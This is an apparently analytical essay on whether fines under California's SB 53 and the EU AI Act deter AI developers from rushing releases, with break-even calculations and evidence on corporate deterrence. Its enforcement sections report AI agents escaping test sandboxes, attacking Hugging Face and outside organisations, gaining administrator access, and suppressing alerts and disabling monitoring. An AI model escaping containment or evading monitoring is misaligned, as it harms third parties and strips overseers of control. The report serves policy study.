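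A lead could be more valuable to a developer with a few very large customers. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's top five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That averages about $2.2 billion a year per customer. If a lead kept one of them from leaving for a year, the developer would gain almost $900 million at a 40 percent margin.

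OpenAI's overall margin of −109 percent is a poor estimate of the margin on revenue from an early release, because much of its spending, such as research, would be the same whichever month a model came out. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services, had an operating margin of 36 percent. A developer with idle computers it has already paid for could keep more than 36 percent of the extra revenue, but one that is short of computers might have to turn away existing customers to serve new ones.

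### Effects on fundraising and research

OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and plans to raise at most another $20 billion. If an early release lifted the valuation by 1 percent, OpenAI could raise the same amount by selling slightly fewer shares, saving its existing owners about $200 million. That is almost three times the $70 million that a one-week head start is worth on the central assumptions. The benefit would be smaller for a company that doesn't need the money. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz.

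The owners' paper wealth would rise by much more than $200 million. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a 1 percent rise in the share price is worth $15 billion to shareholders. Most of that $15 billion cannot be added to the gains estimated above, because a share price already reflects the profits that investors expect. But it could influence an executive who holds shares, since someone with 2 percent of the company would be $300 million richer on paper.

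The estimates also leave out the value of using a model inside the company. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals without it. If a company used a model internally before completing its safety work, and this brought the next model forward by a month, that month would be worth $350 million under the central assumptions, even if the first model never went on sale.

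### How likely punishment would have to be

A fine makes a violation unprofitable only if the chance of punishment, p, exceeds the gain divided by the fine, g/F (the break-even condition is g = pF). If the gain is larger than the fine, this ratio is above one, so even certain punishment would leave the violation profitable.

A maximum of $1 million fails in every case, because even the low estimate for a single week is $5 million.

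The table shows the chance needed under two larger maximum fines. One is $1 million per day of violation, which reaches $90 million after 90 days. The other is 3 percent of yearly turnover, which is $1.6 billion for a developer of Anthropic's size.

| Head start | Estimate | Gain | Chance needed at $1 million a day | Chance needed at 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Low | $5 million | 71% | 0.3% |
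| One week | Central | $70 million | Over 100% | 4% |
| One week | High | $700 million | Over 100% | 44% |
| One month | Low | $28 million | 93% | 2% |
| One month | Central | $350 million | Over 100% | 22% |
| One month | High | $3.25 billion | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| Three months | Low | $135 million | Over 100% | 8% |
| Three months | Central | $1.35 billion | Over 100% | 84% |
| Three months | High | $11.25 billion | Over 100% | Over 100% |

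A daily fine of $1 million could deter only short violations with small gains, and only if punishment was very likely. Under the central assumptions, a three-month head start earns the developer about $15 million a day. To deter that, a daily fine would have to exceed $15 million if punishment was certain, or $75 million if the chance of punishment was one in five.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger, and could plausibly stop a developer from releasing a week early, and perhaps a month early. Whether it could deter a three-month head start depends almost entirely on the assumptions used, because the required chance of being fined ranges from 8 percent to more than 100 percent (meaning that even a certain fine would be too small). These calculations also assume that the Commission would impose the full 3 percent, and quickly. If the developer paid the $1.6 billion fine five years later and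 earned 10 percent a year on the money in the meantime, the fine's present value would be about $1 billion. Even if it were certain, that would be less than the central estimate of the gain from releasing three months early.

Because the maximum fine depends on turnover, it is also much larger for some developers than for others. If a three-month head start were worth $1.35 billion to each of the four companies, the chance of a maximum fine needed to offset that gain would be about 9 percent for Alphabet, 18 percent for Meta and 84 percent for Anthropic. For OpenAI, the gain would exceed the maximum fine. Alphabet and Meta face larger fines mainly because they sell so much advertising, which has little to do with what they would gain from releasing a model early. The EU's formula therefore provides the least deterrence for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses depend most on releasing models.

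### Releasing early everywhere except Europe

A developer could also keep the model out of the EU until the safety work is done. As Stan reported, the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. They do not cover a model that the company sells only outside the EU.

A developer could avoid the risk of an EU fine by releasing early everywhere except Europe, where it would wait until June. Suppose Europe would provide a fifth of the gain from a three-month head start, or $270 million of the $1.35 billion, and the chance of a $1.6 billion fine is 50 percent. Releasing early everywhere would gain the developer $550 million on average, after the expected fine of $800 million. Leaving Europe out until June would gain it $1.08 billion, and waiting everywhere would gain it nothing. It would choose to leave Europe out whenever the chance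 of the fine was above 17 percent.

The EU's fine could therefore delay the European launch without making the developer finish its safety work any sooner. Europeans would get a better-tested model in June but would still be exposed to risks that cross borders, such as a cyberattack by someone using the model in another country.

### Duties that cost little

Fines can more easily outweigh the gain from skipping a duty that costs money but doesn't delay release. Suppose a developer has already assessed a model's risks and only has to publish a summary. If editing and legal review cost $100,000, a $1 million fine makes publishing worthwhile once the chance of being fined for not publishing exceeds 10 percent. If they cost $20,000, a chance above 2 percent is enough. This applies only when the company doesn't mind making the results public, since hiding a bad result can be worth far more than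 $1 million.

With a one-in-five chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $200,000. That is twice the cost of publishing the summary, but less than a thousandth of the $350 million that a one-month head start is worth under the central assumptions. The fine therefore makes it worthwhile for a company to publish every document on time, but the company could still release a system before completing a test its framework required.

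Some duties fall between these extremes, such as running an extra test that costs $2 million but can be done while engineers finish other work. A $1 million fine is too small to make a developer run the test. A fine of $1 million a day would reach $30 million after a month, which would be enough if the chance of punishment was above 7 percent. Daily fines could therefore persuade developers to do a good deal of safety work, provided it did not delay the release.

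Anthropic's position on the two California bills is consistent with this difference in cost but does not prove that cost was the reason. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, which would have barred some releases, and endorsed the far weaker SB 53. A company that already writes a safety framework and publishes its assessments gives up little by supporting a law that requires both.

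### Has legal exposure changed a release?

The clearest examples come from European privacy law. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received the documents it needed to judge the effect on privacy. Google had told the regulator it intended to launch that week, so the product was evidently ready. Bard had been available in the United States and Britain since March, and it reached the EU a month after the postponement.

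The delay had a legal cause, but Google was not responding to a fine. The regulator had objected before the launch, when Google could still avoid a dispute by supplying documents and waiting a month in one region. Google added many languages when it launched in the EU, so a commercial reason could explain some of the earlier gap, but not why Google dropped a launch planned for that week.

Meta's motives are harder to separate. In July 2024, it said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. It was concerned about whether privacy law let it train models on Europeans' posts, not about the AI Act. Yet Meta planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law was nearly identical and allowed similar fines. This suggests that uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law mattered more than the maximum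 fine. Meta was also campaigning for looser rules at the time, and withholding a popular free product put pressure on European officials.

Neither case involved an AI safety law. In both, the company kept its product out of Europe while offering it elsewhere, as the calculation above implies. These cases are good evidence that legal risk can delay a regional launch, but only weak evidence that a fine would make a developer hold back a model worldwide.

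Large legal costs have not obviously slowed Meta's spending on AI. In the third quarter of 2026, it recorded a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). Without the charge, its operating profit would have been $22.9 billion instead of $13 billion. Its capital spending still nearly doubled from a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). But the settlement was not a penalty for releasing a model, so Meta could not have reduced it by delaying one. A fine of the same size for an early release might have had more effect.

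Companies' statements emphasize rivals more than fines. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He thinks the prospectus, which is written to attract investors, understates what the company would give up for safety. Still, if this reading is right, a fine that also delayed competitors' releases would more easily delay Anthropic's.

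The prospectus mentions legal risk, though not mainly as a reason to be more careful. It warns that Anthropic's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Lawyers include such warnings to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Anthropic has changed a release. An internal launch schedule would be much stronger evidence if it showed that the company moved a launch date to finish a required test and recorded the legal reason at the time.

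## Are violations found and punished?

If a one-month head start is worth $350 million, the EU's maximum fine deters a developer of Anthropic's size only when the developer's chance of paying it is above 22 percent. The first year of enforcement gives some evidence about the actual chance. As of 6 December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly fined a frontier developer under an AI safety law. California had been able to seek such fines for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to impose them for four. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

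A violation leads to a fine only if somebody notices it, a regulator decides to pursue it, and the case ends in a penalty. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the probability of a fine, p, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, and the break-even fine for a $200 million gain is $1.6 billion. Making detection certain would only double p to 25 percent, because the regulator might still decline to sue, or lose.

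### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, and concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

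OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before it could fine the company.

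The second accusation came in September, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework describes three tiers of risk for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

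OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports arguments on both sides. OpenAI promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. It does not expressly promise to publish the tier numbers, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But OpenAI also states in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI published nothing about that risk, it would be hard to argue that it had published details of the assessment.

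In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Neither accusation had led to a public case under SB 53 by early December.

The absence of fines is weak evidence that p is low. If all four releases broke the law and each had a one-in-five chance of leading to a fine, the chance of no fines would still be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Regulators also seldom finish a case within months, and OpenAI may not have broken the law.

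The small maximum fine may make enforcement less likely. Four maximum fines would total $4 million, or about 53 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. An attorney general with a limited number of lawyers might prefer a case that could bring a larger penalty, although a first judgment on what a framework commits a developer to would be useful in later cases. Raising the fine, F, could therefore also raise the probability of punishment, p.

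### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. It announced the incident on 21 July.

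California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, which became public in September. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public by saying it kept its tests under strict control. OpenAI had recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted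 messages.

Besides civil penalties, Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI earned nothing from the attack itself. Its gain would be whatever money and time it saved by testing with weaker safeguards.

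OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had cooperated with Bonta's office, strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the incident. The Federal Trade Commission announced its $5 billion Facebook penalty 16 months after opening its investigation, though that case ended in a settlement and Bonta's has only begun. California investigators also had a head start because the victim had discovered the attack and OpenAI had confirmed it. If a developer skipped a safety test, there might be no victim to report it.

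### The gap in SB 53

Bonta's complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public-nuisance laws, not on SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the attack hurt anyone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

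Bonta could have tried to show that OpenAI broke its published framework. But that framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers models in internal use only "in some cases". It also states that OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) with limited outside access. OpenAI could reply that it did use a sandbox, and that it never guaranteed in the framework that no model would escape. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but OpenAI cannot be fined for breaching the framework by breaking a policy that is not in it.

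The older laws avoid these difficulties. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, whether or not they concern a released model. Public-nuisance law lets a court order a company to remove a danger to the community, even if the danger is not catastrophic as SB 53 defines it. Penalties under the unfair competition law could also be larger. It allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading statement or each affected consumer as a violation, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could owe far more than $1 million.

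The drawback of nuisance law is its uncertainty. It does not list the precautions required for testing an AI model, so a developer cannot easily tell how much care is enough, and a judge might decide that the law does not apply to such tests at all. A developer that thinks it can win in court will expect a penalty lower than the amount claimed.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, and was the first major developer to ask for changes.

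The proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably qualify. But Bonta's complaint also describes agents that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems, which would not qualify because OpenAI is not a third party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

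### The European inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

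In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic case concerns a model that reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and demanded more.

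The inquiries had not become formal proceedings by 6 December. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings that month or in January, while a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. A Commission official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc describes another possible argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess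 risk during internal research.

If Scannell is right, the EU can't fine a developer for careless testing, and if the official is right, it can do so only if a model escapes. Suppose careless testing leads to an escape that affects the EU one time in ten, and the Commission fines half of the developers responsible. The chance of a fine is then 5 percent, so the break-even fine for a $200 million gain is $4 billion. That is more than double the estimated maximum for Anthropic and almost four times the maximum for OpenAI.

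The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to investigate a few developers at once, but probably not to check every release closely, since OpenAI alone launched three in about three months. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In California, the complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and they may have other cases.

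Having several regulators makes it more likely that a violation will be punished. In October the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. If three regulators each had an independent one-in-five chance of penalising a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 49 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because the regulators all respond to the same publicised incidents and could all miss the same hidden one.

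### How regulators learn of violations

A regulator is much more likely to hear about some violations than others.

| Violation | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|
| The developer does not publish a required document | Anyone who reads its website |
| A model under test attacks another company | The victim |
| A published summary leaves out a bad test result | Employees, or outside evaluators who test the model |
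| The developer skips a test it promised to run | Employees, or auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| The developer uses an unsafe model internally | Employees |

The public cases so far come from the first two rows. The running example, releasing a model before the required safety work is complete, usually belongs in the fourth row, where outsiders see much less.

SB 53 relies mainly on what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves it to developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. But a developer decides for itself whether an incident meets the legal definition before reporting it to the state. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company analyses each incident and reports those it finds reportable.

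A developer also cannot report an incident that it has not noticed. OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. In October it disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. Bot Mutiny notes that independent experts who advise the Commission have warned that many incidents may go unreported. Outsiders have little way to check how many reports California has received, because the state's anonymised annual summaries of incidents begin only in 2027, according to ZwillGen.

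Employees can reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 forbids developers to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a danger to public safety or a violation of the law. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The term covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed that a colleague had skipped a test might therefore have no protection under these provisions. The EU's AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build products on other developers' models.

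Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Under its framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' input, so it could launch a model without any. An evaluator that hopes for access to the next model also has a reason not to accuse the developer of breaking the law.

Compulsory audits would partly solve this, because the developer could not refuse them. But Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that third-party AI audits still lack agreed methods and certified assessors. Without agreed methods, two auditors could examine the same records and disagree about whether a developer followed its framework.

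### When heavier fines discourage companies from looking

Raising fines can also reduce the evidence available to regulators that depend on companies' own records. Jennifer Arlen described this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that investigates its own conduct prevents some violations, because employees know they are more likely to get caught, but it also produces evidence that regulators can use against it. If the second effect is larger than the first, a heavier fine gives the company a reason to investigate less.

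Suppose a developer's staff commit ten violations a year without the board's knowledge, and regulators discover 10 percent of them. The company would expect one fine a year. Internal reviews would reduce the violations to six, but their written findings would raise the chance of discovery to 30 percent, so the company would expect 1.8 fines a year. The reviews would add $800,000 to its expected annual penalties if each fine were $1 million, and $80 million if each were $100 million.

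Heavier fines do not always have this effect. If the reviews reduced the violations to two, the company would expect only 0.6 fines, and a heavier fine would make the reviews more attractive. In general, reviews increase a company's expected penalties if

n₁q₁ > n₀q₀,

where n is the number of violations, q is the chance that regulators discover each one, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without reviews. The company might still choose to hold reviews if they prevented enough costly accidents.

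The usual remedy is a lower penalty for violations that a company reports itself. Suppose the reviews in the example find all six violations. The company expects to pay 30 percent of the full fine for each one it doesn't report, so it will report them if the reduced fine is less than that.

The company needs a larger discount to start looking for violations than to report those it has already found. If it paid 30 percent of the full fine for each, six reported violations would cost it 1.8 full fines, while a company that never looked would expect to pay only one. The reviews lower its expected penalties only if the reduced fine is below one-sixth of the full amount, or about 17 percent. A 75 percent discount, the largest that the Justice Department offers some companies that fall short of full relief, would leave 25 percent of the fine, so this company would report the violations it had found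 but would not start looking for them.

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a violator reports itself because it would then pay $99 instead of an expected $100. Such a small discount is enough because the violator already knows what it did. A frontier developer's board, however, may not know that a team has skipped a test.

A discount large enough to encourage reviews could weaken deterrence of deliberate violations. If the full fine is $1 billion and the reduced fine is one-sixth of that, a developer could deliberately release a model in violation of the rules, gain $200 million, report itself and pay $167 million. A regulator could prevent this by refusing the discount when senior managers knew about the violation, or by also making the company surrender its gain. In later work with the law professor Reinier Kraakman, Arlen favoured tiered penalties, with lower fines for companies that monitor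 themselves and report violations. If the full fine were $6 billion, a company that reported itself would still owe $1 billion, which is more than the $200 million it gained.

SB 53 sets no discount for self-reporting, though it bases the fine on the severity of the violation, which leaves some room for leniency. Its maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to discourage many internal reviews. Bonta's lawsuit could discourage more of them. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the complaint against the company now includes that number. Other developers might decide it is safer not to count such incidents.

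Developers have other reasons to keep track of escapes, since an escaped agent can damage their own systems as well as other people's. Constantin reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, although none of the incidents triggered SB 53. But all of those disclosures came before Bonta sued. If developers now disclose fewer escapes, regulators will have to work out whether fewer are happening or companies have stopped looking for them.

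## Which sanctions have changed corporate conduct?

Regulators have far more experience punishing polluters, unsafe employers and dishonest banks than punishing AI developers. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources for research on preventing corporate crime and found 265 eligible studies. Few reported results in a form that could be combined, so most of the averages rest on fewer than ten estimates. The table gives the main averages for offending by companies. A positive number means less offending.

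| Measure | How the studies expressed the effect | Estimates | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed laws | Difference in standard deviations | 5 | 0.02 | Narrowly no |
| Punishment | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Difference in standard deviations | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | No |
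| Several kinds of measure together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

Only combined measures had a consistent effect, and it was small. A correlation of 0.11 means that differences in sanctions account for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Studies with weaker methods tended to find more deterrence, so the true effects could be even smaller.

The result for punishment is inconclusive, because the plausible range for the correlation, −0.02 to 0.18, includes both no effect and an effect larger than the one for combined measures. The results for inspections may be contradictory because regulators tend to inspect companies they already suspect. A study that only compares companies with one another can therefore make inspections appear to cause violations.

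A later version of the review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 estimates from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every kind of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommended the "responsive regulation" associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and warnings, then escalates to penalties and finally to closing the business. But some of the same researchers later cautioned against relying on such averages, arguing in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that combining studies is problematic when they define corporate crime so differently.

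Narrower reviews are more encouraging. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) concluded that enforcement substantially reduces later violations, both at the plant that regulators target and at other plants. Evidence also supports treating repeat offenders more severely. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studied American air-pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face more inspections and larger fines. It estimated that treating every offender alike, with total fines unchanged, would raise pollution damage by 164 percent. That figure comes from a model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, not from an actual change in the rules.

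### Paper mills, workplaces and the effect on bystanders

Some of the strongest evidence that fines work comes from American pulp and paper mills, which must regularly report how much pollution they discharge into rivers. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found that in the year after a regulator fined a mill, the violation rate among all mills in that state fell by about two-thirds.

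The other mills in the state improved almost as much as the mill that was fined. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to a change in the regulator's reputation. A fine on one mill convinces the operators of the others that the regulator is serious, so they raise their estimate of p, the probability of having to pay. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

A mill that has just had an unusually bad year would probably improve even without a fine, so the fall in the fined mill's discharges could partly be chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the improvement at neighbouring mills. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) also found that mills already well within their limits cut their discharges further after a fine elsewhere in the state. Discharges vary from day to day, so a mill that fears a fine has reason to keep a wider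 margin below its limits.

Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares employers just above the cutoff with employers just below it, who owed almost the same fine but got no press release.

After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Employers seemed to worry mainly about how their own workers would react to bad publicity.

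The study of mills found that fines improved conduct, and the study of workplaces found that publicity did. These findings are compatible because OSHA's press releases announced penalties, so other employers also learned from them that the regulator was active. Both studies found that most of the benefit came from companies that had not been punished, an effect that counting repeat offenders would miss.

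Inspections have worked in some places and not in others. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared employers that California's workplace regulator had chosen at random for inspection with employers it had not inspected. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent.

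In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the environmental regulator to double its inspections of randomly chosen factories, and compliance rose only slightly. Their paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), suggests that the extra visits were badly targeted. The regulator usually punished only extreme polluters, and it was already good at finding them.

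### When customers punish a company

A fine may be only a small part of what a company loses when its misconduct becomes public. Economists estimate the rest by subtracting the fine and other legal costs from the drop in the company's market value on the news. They attribute the remainder to lost reputation, meaning that customers buy less and lenders and suppliers demand better terms.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies that the SEC had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For every $100 million by which false accounts had inflated a company's market value, the company lost, on average, that $100 million when the truth came out, plus $36 million for expected legal penalties and $271 million for its damaged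 reputation.

These estimates count any loss the researchers could not otherwise explain as reputational damage. That would include losses from investors also learning that the company's honest business was less profitable than they had thought.

American cases often become public in stages, so it is hard to tell which announcement moved the share price. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by using British cases, in which regulators announced nothing until they imposed a penalty. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it was measurable only when the misconduct had harmed the company's customers or investors rather than outsiders.

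The difference arises because customers and investors can change the terms on which they deal with a company. Clients who learn that their bank cheated other clients have reason to leave, because it could cheat them too. People who live downstream from a factory usually buy nothing from it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' share prices fell by only about as much as their legal penalties.

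Much of the harm that AI safety laws address would fall on outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. OpenAI's sales grew quickly in the quarter when it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody knows how much faster they would have grown without it. But a business that gives AI agents access to its computers might see itself as a possible victim and switch to a rival developer.

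When customers ignore the harm a company does to others, legal penalties have to provide nearly all the deterrence. A regulator that reduces a safety fine because it expects the market to punish the developer would be relying on a loss that may never come. But a listed developer that misleads investors about safety could lose far more than the fine.

*Does Conviction Matter?* (Alexander and Arlen, 2018) questions whether a criminal conviction damages a company's reputation more than a settlement, such as a deferred prosecution agreement. Customers and investors respond to what they learn about the company's conduct. These agreements usually include a detailed statement of the facts, as guilty pleas do, so a conviction adds little information. Conviction matters more where the law attaches further consequences to it. For example, the US government must exclude companies convicted of certain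 health-care crimes from programmes such as Medicare, which could ruin a drug maker.

Prosecutors may also overestimate how often a conviction destroys a company. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2013) found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. But prosecutors may have avoided charging the most fragile companies, so this does not show that any company would survive a conviction.

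### Making executives pay

Sanctions on individuals can affect executives whose bonuses exceed their share of a company's fine. Executives already face serious consequences for accounting fraud. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for such fraud. By the end of enforcement proceedings, 93 percent had lost their jobs. Twenty-eight percent faced criminal charges, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

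Those figures cover only people who were caught, so they don't measure how many others were deterred. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) provides better evidence that personal liability changes decisions, using banks in nineteenth-century New England. When a bank failed, its managers could lose their own property and, at first, much of their wives' property. New laws then protected the wives' property, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more heavily and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was largest where the wife was rich.

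The managers otherwise did the same job, so the study isolates the effect of personal risk well. But they were liable for their banks' losses even if no one had broken a rule. A criminal penalty that prosecutors seldom seek would probably have less effect. The penalty would also have to reach the people who decide on a release, and in a large company each of them can blame someone else for a missing test.

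Legislators have nevertheless proposed severe personal penalties. The FRONTIER Act would impose prison terms. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI and imprison developers for up to 20 years if they ignored the rules, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

Recovering an executive's pay, often called a clawback, is a milder option. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily later had to correct their accounts less often. A second study by the same team (2015) found that managers partly switched from manipulating the accounts to raising short-term profit by cutting spending on things like research. The clawbacks did not cover these cuts.

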